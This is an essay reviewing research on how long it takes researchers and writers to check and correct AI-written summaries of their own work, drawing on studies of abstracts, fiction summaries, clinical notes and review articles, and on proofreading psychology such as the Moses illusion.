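# The cost of checking AI summaries of one's own work

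## What does it cost to check an AI summary of your own work?

A researcher has finished a paper and needs an abstract, the paragraph of about 200 words that many people will read instead of the paper. The researcher gives the full text to a language model, which returns a well-written abstract within seconds. As the named author, the researcher is responsible for every sentence in it, so someone has to check that each one is accurate.

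*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), makes humans "ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of anything that AI helped to produce, because AI output can sound authoritative and still be wrong or incomplete. Such an arrangement is usually called a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must review or approve what an AI system produces or does before it takes effect. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a human *on* the loop, where the system acts first and staff look at its actions afterwards.

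Reading the draft takes the researcher a minute or so. Going back to the source takes longer, and how much longer is hard to tell from the draft. Suppose the abstract says "the effect held in all three datasets". An author who remembers the results table can approve the sentence immediately, but one who ran the analysis eight months ago has to open the table, and may find that the effect held in two datasets and was borderline in the third. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on AI in research, argues that the time needed depends on how new the claim is, what evidence is available, how expert the checker is and how much is at stake, and that nobody can infer it from the length of the output. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) divides the work of verifying a scientific text into components and observes that a skim is enough for some, while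 others require the checker to work through the logic of the argument.

The next step is correcting the summary. This takes seconds for a wrong number once the right one is known, but fixing a wrong emphasis can mean rewriting half the paragraph.

The remaining cost is the harm done by errors still in the text after checking. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) gives an example. Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student, had published a paper on radioactive particles left by British atomic tests, based on 51 measurements. The publisher, Elsevier, added an AI-written question-and-answer section below the abstract online, which gave the number of measurements as three. Nobody had asked Williams-Hoffman to check it. She found it herself, and she needed several weeks and many messages to get it corrected. She said she would throw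 out any paper in her field that had analysed only three samples, so readers who believed the AI text had good reason to dismiss hers.

### The simple time test

Checking (reading the draft, comparing it with its source and deciding whether each statement is right) takes minutes, and so does correcting. One can add the two and set them against the time it would take to write the abstract by hand. The draft saves time if

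checking time + correcting time < writing time.

If an abstract would take an hour to write, and the AI draft takes 15 minutes to check and 10 to correct, the researcher saves 35 minutes. Prompting the model and waiting for its output also take time, which reduces that saving slightly for an abstract.

A bad enough draft doesn't save time. Translators, who have edited machine output for much longer than researchers have, often report that a sentence with too many problems is easier to translate from scratch than to repair, according to *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019). A researcher has to read a draft to find out that it is this bad, so one who throws it away has spent time checking it and still has the whole abstract to write.

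OpenAI has published a version of this test for longer jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, modelled an expert who gets a draft from an AI model, reviews it, and does the task by hand if the draft is unsatisfactory. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on measuring the time that AI saves, lays out the figures. An unaided expert needs 404 minutes on average. GPT-5, a model from 2025, produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, review takes 109, and graders rated the draft better than the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61%, the average task takes

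4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. OpenAI's announcement had said "roughly 100x faster", a figure that counts only the model's time.

The 1.12 figure may not apply to the researcher with the abstract. A draft that only equals the expert's work would presumably be good enough, so 61% probably overstates the share of tasks that would need redoing. The 109 minutes is the time graders took to compare finished pieces of work, and a person checking a summary of their own paper might be much quicker.

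### Why the test leaves something out

Lijo points out that the GDPval calculation also assumes perfect review, and the simple time test makes the same assumption. Lijo illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which two analysts get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which contains figures from three companies' filings and would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

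On the time test, the careful analyst saved 56 minutes and the careless one saved 84. The test gives better scores to people who check less, and the best score to someone who signs without reading. Lijo describes the careless analyst as having "borrowed twenty-eight minutes against two wrong figures". Whoever finds those figures later will lose that time, and perhaps much more. To count this, the test needs another term for the loss from each missed error.

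Timing people can show that they spend less time checking a summary than writing one, but not whether they checked it well or stopped early.

### What can be wrong with a draft

A *faithfulness error* is a statement in a summary that the source contradicts or does not support. For example, a summary might say that a study made three measurements when it made 51.

An *omission* is something important in the source that the summary leaves out. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions for hospital patients, counts missing information as an omission only if it is in the reference text and is necessary for safe and effective care. For example, if a discharge sheet named a patient's new blood thinner but left out the instruction to stop the old one, the missing instruction would count.

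*Overgeneralisation* means stating a finding more broadly than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, give the case of a trial in which dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, beat placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A LLaMA model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The 26 weeks are gone, and so is the comparison with placebo. (The sentence also drops the finding that the drug had no effect on body mass index, so a strict checker could mark an omission as well.)

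Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three signs of overgeneralisation: a claim about a measured group becomes a claim about a whole category, the past tense becomes the present, or a description becomes a recommendation. The change can be tiny. In one pair of texts, coffee that "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats became coffee that "does not significantly increase" them. Overgeneralisation is a faithfulness error because the source does not support the broader claim, but it is easy to miss because no single word need be false. Two careful people can also count different numbers of these errors in the same draft. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original wording as their standard and did not ask whether the broader claim was true, but an author who is confident of the result may be happy to keep the present tense.

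*For the record*, a review of ambient scribes (software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note), explains another difficulty with omissions: the checker must recognise what is absent, whereas other errors are visible on the page. Reading the draft sentence by sentence will not reveal an omission, so the checker must also go through the source and check whether the draft includes each important point. This separate pass takes additional time.

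### Who is checking

The researcher with the abstract is doing *self-verification*, which means checking a text about their own work. A fellow expert who knows the field but took no part in the work could also check the abstract, as could an outsider who knows neither the field nor the work.

Authors and outside readers do not see the same things in an AI summary. In December 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery began showing AI-written summaries by default on the pages of papers in its digital library, with the authors' own abstracts behind a tab. Authors complained, and the association soon reversed the default. In *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?*, Nelson (2026), writing as a member of the library's board, describes subtle errors in such summaries that perhaps only the author could detect. Nelson then read AI summaries of a preprint on proteins as an outsider and,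 with nothing else to judge them against, answered "I guess so" to whether they were good.

Nelson suspects that people judge AI summaries most harshly in their own field and less harshly the further a subject is from it, but says the evidence is anecdotal. Harsher judgments are also not necessarily more accurate, since Nelson says that authors who know a machine wrote the text will criticize its phrasing even when they can find no real error.

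Most studies test fellow experts rather than the people who did the work. *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, a typical example, had eight experts score abstracts of 30 published papers that other people had written. The AI-written abstracts averaged 4.72 out of 10, and the real ones 8.09. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) recruited about 300 people with a background in computer science to edit AI-written and human-written abstracts of 45 published papers. The study calls these people "authors", but they had not done the work in the papers. Hazra and colleagues explain that using researchers who were just finishing their own studies would have been more realistic, but also expensive and "prohibitively slow". One of the rare exceptions is a study of fiction, *Reading Subtext*, in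 which Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had writers judge AI summaries of their own unpublished stories.

A result for one kind of checker may not hold for another, and the direction of the difference is hard to guess. Participants in the experiment by Hazra and colleagues had to read an excerpt from an unfamiliar paper before they could judge its abstract. The paper's author could skip that step, so the participants' times probably overstate how long self-verification takes. But an author can also check a draft from memory without opening the paper, which is quick but omits the comparison with the source that a fellow expert has to make.

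### What researchers can measure

Translation research divides the effort of editing machine output into three kinds, a distinction that *Estimating post-editing effort* credits to Krings. Temporal effort is the time taken, technical effort is the changes made to the text, and cognitive effort is the thinking. Studies of AI summaries measure each of these, and some also measure how well the checking worked.

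Time seems the most straightforward measure, but it has to be time spent on checking itself. Sessions in the experiment by Hazra and colleagues took 68 minutes on average, but that covers three abstracts and several questionnaires, with no separate figure for checking.

*Edit distance* is the number of single-character changes between the draft and the edited text. *Time Is Effort* (2025), a study of grammar-correction tools, classes such measures as technical effort, separate from time and thought. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* divides the smallest possible number of changes by the length of the longer text, so that long and short summaries are comparable. Edit distance is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how important a change is. Turning "three" into "51" takes only five changes, yet it would have corrected the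 error that harmed Williams-Hoffman. Hazra and colleagues print two edited versions of one AI-written abstract, at edit distances of 99 and 120, in which the visible changes are swaps such as "provide" for "achieve" and "overcomes" for "circumvents".

The *detection rate* is the share of a draft's errors that a checker finds. If a draft has ten errors and the checker finds seven, the rate is 70% and the other three go out under the checker's name. Computing the rate requires knowing about every error in the draft, so researchers often use *planted errors*, which they put into the draft themselves.

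Researchers can also ask people how much effort the checking took or how much time it saved. This captures mental effort, which a keystroke log does not, but people are poor judges of their own speed. Lijo notes that software developers in a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, misjudged their speed-up by about 40 percentage points.

Edit distance is probably the most tempting of these measures because the software collects it anyway, but a lightly edited draft isn't necessarily a good one. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports editing figures for 960 notes drafted by an ambient scribe. The median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. As Poursoltan and colleagues write, minimal editing may reflect an accurate model or insufficient scrutiny. Accuracy alone is hard to accept as the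 explanation because physicians varied so widely, with one changing 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%. Specialty accounts for some of that variation (ear, nose and throat doctors edited far more than family doctors did), but personal habit very likely does too.

Heavy editing isn't a reliable sign of quality either. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), a follow-up analysis of abstract editing, found that people made about 300 edit actions per abstract, but only two of the linguistic scores changed significantly. Both changes were in the AI-written abstracts, and one was a decrease.

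When a draft has been only lightly edited, someone has to compare the final text with its source again to tell whether the draft was good or the reviewer didn't read it. That person's judgement needs checking too. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI models and hospital staff extracted the same quality measures from patient records. When the two disagreed, the staff were wrong nearly half the time.

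## Are people good at checking summaries of their own work?

Doctors check AI notes of their own consultations every day, but outside medicine only a few studies have shown people AI summaries of their own work. In those studies, people checked quickly and found many errors. We don't know what share of the errors they caught, because none of the researchers planted errors. Experiments on reading give some reasons to expect authors to do well, but they also show that people overlook mistakes they could easily correct.

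### Writers and their own stories

The best figures on speed come from Subbiah and colleagues' study of fiction. Nine writers, eight of whom had a degree in writing, supplied 25 short stories that they had never put online, so the models could not have seen them or any commentary on them in training. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 each summarized all the stories, except that Claude refused two because of their content. The writers then rated the summaries of their own stories from 1 to 4 for coverage of the plot, faithfulness, coherence and analysis of the themes.

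On the rating form, a 4 for faithfulness meant that everything in the summary was correct. GPT-4 got a 4 on 44% of its summaries, Claude on 30% and Llama on 8%. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that all three models made faithfulness mistakes in more than half of their summaries, but that count includes summaries that got a 3, which meant "mostly accurate" with some unclear details. The models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but what the writers did is still informative.

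An outsider could easily accept some of the mistakes. In one story, the writer used the line "The cold settled into me" to mean that the narrator died on a mountain, but in the summary the narrator decides to stay at the summit. Another summary described a character's relationship with their mother as difficult. In the story the two are close, and the difficulty is that the mother has almost died of cancer.

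Writers took about 5 to 10 minutes to rate the summaries of one of their own stories, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes for the same task. Both figures are rough estimates, and the researchers' time includes reading the story, which the writers didn't need to do. The average story was about 3,200 words long, which takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, and longer if its meaning is hard to find. Reading probably explains only part of the gap, so the researchers must also have spent a good deal of time going back and forth between the summaries and the text.

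The writers can't have spent much time checking the summaries against their stories. The three summaries of a story together averaged nearly 1,400 words, which take about six minutes to read. Someone who finished in 5 to 10 minutes had a few minutes at most to score and rank the summaries, and hardly any to open the story, so the figure measures how long it takes to check summaries from memory.

The same study suggests that the writers may have missed errors in this quick pass. Seven of the nine later agreed to go through the summaries again and highlight individual errors, which was optional because it took much longer. They marked an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in summaries rated a perfect 4 for faithfulness, and 0.87 in summaries rated 3. By the rating form's definition, a summary rated 4 should have had none. Some of these errors may be quibbles that a writer had noticed the first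 time and forgiven, and a few bad summaries could have raised the average.

We don't know how many errors the writers missed on both passes, but they were far stricter than Claude. When Subbiah and colleagues had Claude score the summaries for faithfulness, it gave full marks to 85% of them, compared with 27% for the writers.

### Researchers and their own papers

The evidence is thinner for scientific papers. In *Generative AI as a Tool for Environmental Health Research Translation*, Anderson, Kanneganti and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write four texts about each of five published papers: a 500-word summary, a summary at an eighth-grade reading level, the most important finding, and the study's real-world impacts. One author of each paper rated the texts. The instructions said only that "summaries were written about their work" and did not mention AI, which should limit the bias against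 machine text that Nelson described.

The average rating was 3.9 out of 5. The 500-word summaries scored lowest, at 3.4, and the statements of the main finding scored highest, at 4.1. Two authors thought the language was still too technical for the public.

The texts averaged a respectable 3.9, even though one referred to survey questions about pollution and greenness around the home that the study had never asked. Another linked wellbeing to cardiovascular disease, when the paper had linked it to the *risk* of cardiovascular disease. We can't tell from an average rating whether an author missed such a mistake or noticed it and was lenient. Anderson and colleagues had one author rate each paper's summaries once, and they acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure agreement between raters. Asking two co-authors of the same paper to check separately would have helped, because an error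 that one found and the other passed would be a known miss.

They also didn't time anyone. They compare the seconds ChatGPT needs with the roughly five hours it reportedly takes to write a plain-language summary for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The comparison leaves out the time the author spends checking, as did OpenAI's "100x faster" claim.

A study of AI podcasts used the same method with ten papers from a journal of cardiovascular nursing. The researchers sent each paper's authors a podcast about it, made with Google's NotebookLM, without telling them where it came from. The authors then filled in a questionnaire and gave a half-hour interview. According to the European Society of Cardiology (2025), most of them called the podcasts reliable, but some reported inaccuracies, missing context, wrongly used medical terms and hype such as "groundbreaking". I expect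 authors to miss more errors in a podcast than in a written summary, because a listener can't easily go back over a doubtful sentence or compare it with the paper.

Withholding the fact that AI had made the podcast seems to have kept only half the authors from suspecting it. When the interviewers asked whether learning this would surprise them, five said yes and five said no. Experts do somewhat better with written summaries. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers picked out the one expert-written summary among three AI-written ones 64% of the time. Some raters in the study by Anderson and colleagues may also have guessed that AI was involved, although fewer people would have thought of it in early 2023.

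In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) gave their own unreleased paper to five models from early 2026 and asked each for an abstract of 100 to 200 words. They told the models to keep quantities exact and to add nothing that the paper did not state. The researchers then compared each claim with the paper and found eight errors, with at least one in every abstract.

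Claude's abstract named Cohen's kappa as the measure of agreement between annotators, but the paper used Krippendorff's alpha. It also counted eight linguistic metrics instead of seven. Gemini's abstract misnamed FaStFact, a method for verifying facts, as "FactCheck". GPT's named the wrong model as closest to the human writers. Qwen's gave a range of 0.08 to 0.13 for one method, while the paper gives 0.04 to 0.13 for four methods together.

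This evidence comes from a single paper. Liu and colleagues argue in it that human summaries are still better, so they had a motive to look hard for errors, while a researcher who wants to submit by midnight has a motive to check quickly. They don't say how long the comparison took or estimate what it missed. Still, these are the errors that a present-day author has to catch, and they are small, with nothing in the abstracts that reads oddly.

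Other authors have found errors by chance in published summaries. Madison Williams-Hoffman read an AI summary that said her study had three measurements, when it had 51. Her team had collected 11 seabed samples, split ten of them into 50 batches, and analysed the last one as a control. According to Times Higher Education, the AI had apparently confused her methods with those of an earlier study she cited. Elsevier told the magazine that it ran trials of such summaries "with human oversight", but Williams-Hoffman caught the mistake herself. A colleague of hers who studies bushfires found similar mistakes in an AI summary of his own paper and never got an answer from the journal.

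In December 2025 a social network user, wilbowma, urged authors to check the AI summaries of their papers in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) digital library, after finding subtle inaccuracies in every one of several summaries. Such reports show that authors catch some errors that a publisher has let through, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because an author who doesn't notice the errors in a summary has no reason to complain.

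### What an author doesn't have to look up

Williams-Hoffman could tell that "three" was wrong without opening her paper, while an outsider would have had to find the methods section and work out how 11 samples became 51 measurements. Authors save more time over outsiders when the evidence for a statement is more scattered.

Familiarity with a study probably saves the most effort in checking what the study didn't do. The person who designed a survey knows whether it asked about greenness around the home. To establish that it didn't, an outsider has to read the whole questionnaire, or the whole paper if the questionnaire isn't available.

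Authors also know things that are not in the source, and this can make them worse checkers of faithfulness. According to Kimi's abstract of the paper by Liu and colleagues, GPT and Claude were the most similar in style, but the paper singles out no such pair. If one of the researchers remembered from the raw data that those two did come out closest, they might well approve the sentence because it is true. It would still be a faithfulness error, because a reader would find no support for it in the paper. The story about the mountain has the same complication in reverse, since the writer was judging the summary partly by what the line about the cold was meant to convey.

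Memory also fades, probably unevenly. An author may remember for years that a treatment worked but forget within months whether the sample was 212 or 221. If so, checking from memory is most reliable for an abstract's main claims and least reliable for its numbers and names, which make up much of the list that Liu and colleagues compiled.

Sometimes no author is available to check a summary. Nelson writes that the ACM's library has many older papers whose authors nobody can reach, and that neither an opt-in nor an opt-out rule for authors would deal adequately with them. One of the ACM's journals goes back to 1954.

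### Missing an error one could correct

Most people say "two" if someone asks them how many of each animal Moses brought aboard the Ark, even though nearly all of them know that the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*, in which a person overlooks a false detail in a question despite having the knowledge to reject it. Erickson and Mattson described it in 1981, and *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls it a very robust effect.

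Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether experts are immune to missing errors in their own field. Graduate students of biology and history answered questions from both fields while watching for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were in fact searching for gold, in California. The students fell for fewer false questions in their own field than in the other, but they still fell for some.

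They missed some errors even when the experimenters had printed the false word in bold and underlined it, so they probably hadn't just skipped over it. Cantor and Marsh think that people often judge a statement by whether it seems to fit what they know, without retrieving the actual fact to compare. This shortcut is quick and usually gives the right answer, but it means that someone checking an abstract may miss an error even when looking straight at the wrong word.

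People are much more likely to miss a false detail when it is close to the true one. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* attributes the illusion to the relation in meaning between the two names, and it disappears if the question has Nixon loading the Ark. Language models produce text that is plausible in its context, so their errors are rarely as obvious as "Nixon" and tend to be close to the right detail, such as "FactCheck" for "FaStFact" or one agreement statistic for another. If the illusion works on authors as it does on students, authors are most likely to miss these substitutions.

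Missing an error can also affect the checker's own memory. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that failing to notice a false detail harms what people later remember. Cantor and Marsh found that students later repeated the errors less often in their own field. An author who has approved an abstract with a wrong statistic might then repeat it in a talk. This is speculation, since the experiments tested general and textbook knowledge rather than people's own research. If it does happen, a second check by the same person would be less reliable than the first.

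### Is machine text about your work like your own text?

Many writers believe they can't proofread their own work because they see what they meant to write. *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (Daneman and Stainton, 1993) tested this belief. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, they looked for errors in one of three texts: their own essay, another student's essay they had never seen, or another student's essay after reading a clean copy of it. A typical error was "student like" for "student life".

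In a study by Daneman and Stainton, students found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones, as folk wisdom predicts. But they found more errors in another student's essay if they had read a clean copy first. After a second experiment, in which students waited two weeks before proofreading, Daneman and Stainton concluded that people probably miss errors in their own text because they are extremely familiar with it, not because they wrote it.

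The effect has not held up very well. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* describes two later experiments that tracked readers' eye movements. The first found no disadvantage for one's own writing. In the second, participants studied their own text until they were overfamiliar with it, and the effect was weak and not statistically significant. The experiments showed more reliably that people detect wrong words less often than misspellings. AI drafts contain almost no misspellings, so the errors left in them are the kind people miss more often.

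An author checking an AI summary of their own paper didn't write the summary, so they have no remembered wording to read in place of the printed words. In that respect, the author resembles the students who checked somebody else's essay on familiar content, who did best of all. But the comparison holds only loosely, because those students had seen a correct version of the text they were checking, and an author with a new AI abstract has not.

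An AI summary may also reuse more of the source's wording than it seems to. Subbiah and colleagues found that about 23% of the two-word sequences in GPT-4's summaries also occurred in the stories, and that the longest copied passage averaged nearly six words. Some of the writers complained that this came close to plagiarism. Liu and colleagues found that newer models follow the order of the source more closely than human summarisers do. An author checking such a summary will therefore see many familiar phrases in a familiar order, and the students had trouble noticing changed words in their own phrases.

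The proofreading experiments also used slips such as "like" for "life", which a reader can find without knowing anything about the subject, whereas a sentence with a wrong sample size still reads normally. The Moses experiments are a closer match for errors of fact, because there too the reader has to notice that a fluent sentence written by someone else conflicts with something they know. But an author checking a summary has usually spent months on the facts in question. That should reduce the illusion further than a graduate degree does, though no experiment has measured by how much.

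Fluency is probably one factor in how well people check summaries of their own work. In Thesislink's *AI Can Turn Research Papers into Podcasts*, a researcher describes listening to an AI podcast about their own PhD thesis. The host got the title wrong, saying "Humanisation" instead of "Dehumanisation", and many sentences were so garbled that the researcher was hardly concerned with inaccuracies in the content. Nobody would approve a draft like that by accident, but a polished draft can contain errors without such obvious signs.

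### Does drafting teach the checker something?

*The Verification Bottleneck*, an American Medical Writers Association (AMWA) article on a 2026 conference talk by Joshua Kim, argues that medical writers learn a trial's data by writing the clinical study report, the long document in which a company presents the trial's results to regulators. The writer often didn't run the trial, but by the end knows which outcomes mattered, where the trial's plan was ambiguous and why certain numbers look the way they do. If an AI tool writes the report, the reviewer gets it sooner but has to reconstruct all of that context from scratch.

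AMWA adds that human writers hedge when they are unsure, and that reviewers have learned to check those passages more closely. Language models don't hedge in the same way, so reviewers lose a guide to where the problems are, as well as the knowledge to recognise them.

The argument is plausible, and if it is right, it would change the calculation in the time test. Writing a document without AI would also prepare the writer to check it, revise it and answer questions about it, so an hour saved on the draft might be spent on extra checking later. But AMWA cites no test of this, and its advice that teams give drafting and verification to different people is hard to square with the argument. A separate reviewer sees the draft fresh, but starts with even less of the knowledge that drafting is supposed to build.

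Psychologists have studied a related phenomenon called the *generation effect*, in which people remember material better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. *Processing strategies and the generation effect* reports that once participants had experienced how much less they remembered from reading, they read later items more effectively, and the advantage of generating disappeared. Perhaps a reviewer who knows that reading can leave them remembering less could likewise learn as much from reading an AI draft closely as from writing one. However, a memory test on short items is very different from reviewing a clinical study report, and close reading also takes time.

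The argument seems weaker at first for the researcher with the abstract, who planned the study, ran it and wrote the paper, and can't lose much knowledge by skipping the last 200 words. The writers in the study by Subbiah and colleagues were in the same position, since they had written every word of their stories. So were the authors in the study by Anderson and colleagues, whose papers came out in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. But their speed and accuracy may not carry over to an author who has also used AI to run the analysis and write the paper, and who first sees some of its details in the summary.

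Nobody seems to have run a direct test yet, though it would not be hard. Half of a group of researchers would write up their own study by hand while the other half edited an AI draft. A month later, everyone would check an abstract of their own study with errors planted in it.

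## Is editing an AI-written abstract or article faster than writing one?

For a short summary, editing an AI draft is probably faster than writing one from scratch. The best estimate of the time saved is 30 to 40%, even though the draft takes only seconds to produce. Results for long articles disagree. In one set of experiments, AI cut the total hours by more than half on one topic and nearly doubled them on another. No experiment seems to have timed researchers both writing and editing abstracts of their own papers, so this evidence comes from people in somewhat different situations, most of whom used models that are now obsolete.

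### Ten medical writers

McMinn, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing*, came closest to testing whether checking and correcting a summary takes less time than writing one. Ten professional medical writers turned abstracts of studies on rare diseases into plain-language summaries for the public. Each writer wrote two summaries by hand, revised one ChatGPT draft, and revised three drafts from a specialised tool. Both kinds of draft came from GPT-3.5, but the tool summarised each part of the abstract separately and then ran the result through software trained on medical language. The writers always had the original abstract for comparison, and they stopped when they thought they had a good first draft.

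A summary took 165 minutes to write by hand, 115 with a ChatGPT draft and 98 with a draft from the tool. The tool's saving of 67 minutes was statistically significant, but ChatGPT's saving of 50 minutes was not. ChatGPT may still have saved time, because only ten of the 60 summaries began as ChatGPT drafts, and a sample that small can easily miss a real effect. The 17-minute difference between the two kinds of draft could also be due to chance.

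The instructions also gave the tool an advantage. Writers had to keep the structure of its drafts but could reorganise ChatGPT's, which presumably took some of the extra time. The tool is proprietary, and the study's first and last authors worked for Sorcero, an AI company that appears to sell it. The writers also reported their own times. Still, recording the minutes after each summary is easier than judging how much faster one has become, which the software developers in METR's study got badly wrong.

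The writers who started from AI drafts don't seem to have produced worse summaries. Three experts, who didn't know how each summary was produced, gave those written from scratch an average of 3.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 4.0 for those that began with ChatGPT and 3.9 for those that began with the tool. These are overall ratings rather than counts of remaining errors, so a summary with one serious mistake could still have scored well. The AI mistakes that McMinn and colleagues mention from the project include calling a placebo "fake medicine" and describing a survey about obesity as one about long COVID.

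Mental effort fell less than time did. On a nine-point scale, the writers rated the effort at 6.0 by hand, 5.8 with ChatGPT and 5.0 with the tool. The average edit distance was 1,779 characters for ChatGPT drafts and 1,566 for the tool's, more than half the length of a 450-word text, which has roughly 2,700 characters. Some of the changes were probably additions to drafts that were too short.

The researcher with the abstract could save either more time than these writers or less. The writers could reread their source, a few hundred words long, in about three minutes, and they probably spent most of their time replacing technical terms with plain words. The researcher can keep the technical terms but has to check the draft against a whole paper.

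### How much people change an AI abstract

Hazra and colleagues had many more participants, but they measured changes to the text, not the time each draft took. Their 297 participants each edited three abstracts of computer science papers. Some got the published abstracts, and others got versions by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Only some people in each group knew whether a human or an AI had written the text. Each abstract appeared next to an excerpt with the paper's main content. Participants earned $15, plus another $15 if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their three abstracts.

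Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published one, without knowing where the draft had come from, and the majority decided.

| Draft | Mean edit distance (characters) | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source undisclosed | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written, source undisclosed | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

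Participants who didn't know the source changed about 65 fewer characters in AI text than in human text. Those who knew that a human had written the abstract also held back, perhaps out of respect for the author. The smaller drop for AI text, from 245 to 211, could be chance. (In their conclusion, Hazra and colleagues write that AI abstracts received more extensive edits when participants knew the source, but their own averages go the other way.)

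Participants with a PhD reversed the main pattern by changing AI abstracts more than human ones when they didn't know the source. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the quirks of AI text, while less experienced ones mistake its fluency for quality. Four in five participants were students, so the averages probably understate how much the typical author of a paper would change an AI abstract. The changes may still have been shallow. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, the follow-up analysis of the keystrokes, found that people with at least a master's degree restructured AI abstracts much less when they knew the source, and swapped words and phrases instead.

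People probably changed the AI abstracts less partly because they were easier to read. Participants rated the AI abstracts 73 out of 100 for readability and the human ones 68, and they edited texts less when they found them readable. Readability is a fair reason to leave a sentence's style alone, but it doesn't show that the sentence is accurate.

The acceptance rates are inconclusive. None of the differences between them was statistically significant, and reviewers scored no unedited abstracts, so there is no baseline for judging how much the editing helped. Acceptance was also oddly defined as a score above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant that the edited abstract was as good as the published one. The reviewers were probably scoring generously, because their scores, taken literally, mean that they preferred the edited version nearly three-quarters of the time, even when it was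 just the published abstract reworked by a stranger.

Each 68-minute session covered three abstracts, so participants spent at most about 23 minutes on each on average, including reading the excerpt. The keystrokes suggest that they spent little of this time typing. A typical burst of edits lasted 16 seconds and followed a 34-second pause, in which the participant may have been reading, thinking or doing something unrelated. These figures combine human and AI drafts. Someone could use the keystroke timestamps to work out whether the AI drafts were quicker to edit, but not whether editing is faster than writing, because nobody in the experiment wrote an abstract from scratch.

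Hazra and colleagues also made the participants' job easier by checking the excerpts for accuracy before GPT-4o wrote abstracts from them. Drafts from full papers can need much more repair. *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* used a tool based on GPT-3.5, and three of the 30 AI abstracts had the wrong conclusion. On average, the experts rated AI abstracts with four subheadings 5.5 out of 10 and those with none 4.1.

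Even with four subheadings, the AI abstracts averaged 72 words of conclusions and 59 of results, while the published ones averaged 41 and 85. To fix such an abstract, a researcher has to shorten the conclusions and go back to the paper for the missing results, which is much of the work of writing one. Nobody edited these abstracts, so the time this would take can only be guessed.

### Three review articles

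A review article takes much more work than an abstract and mostly summarises other people's work, but three experiments from 2024 are useful here because the teams recorded their hours at each stage. A group at Indiana University wrote review articles on three topics, using up to three methods for each. In the human version, people did everything. In the AI-only version, ChatGPT 4.0 supplied the literature and wrote the first draft. In the AI-assisted version, it wrote the draft from references the human team had collected. The co-authors then checked and edited every draft until it was fit to publish.

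Three papers from 2024 give the hours spent on an article. *Use of AI Language Engine ChatGPT 4.0 to Write a Scientific Review* (Margetts, Karnik and colleagues) covers an article on Alzheimer's disease and bone, *Using AI to Write a Review Article* (Nazzal, Morris and colleagues) covers one on the nervous system and fracture healing, and *The Utility of AI in Writing a Scientific Review Article* (Awosanya, Harris and colleagues) covers one on COVID-19 and musculoskeletal health. The hours below are rounded, so some rows don't add up exactly.

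| Topic and version | Preparation | Literature and outline | Writing | Fact-checking | Editing | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, human | 0 | 14 | 29 | 0 | 33 | 2 | **78** |
| Alzheimer's, AI-only | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 1 | **36** |
| Alzheimer's, AI-assisted | 6 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 27 | 1 | **65** |
| Fractures, human | 0 | 50 | 32 | 0 | 84 | 1 | **168** |
| Fractures, AI-only | 5 | 3 | 11 | 27 | 66 | 6 | **118** |
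| Fractures, AI-assisted | 8 | 50 | 33 | 7 | 63 | 3 | **165** |
| COVID-19, human | 0 | 46 | 13 | 0 | 54 | 2 | **115** |
| COVID-19, AI-only | – | – | 2 | 28 | – | – | **abandoned** |
| COVID-19, AI-assisted | 13 | 46 | 19 | 11 | 128 | 2 | **219** |

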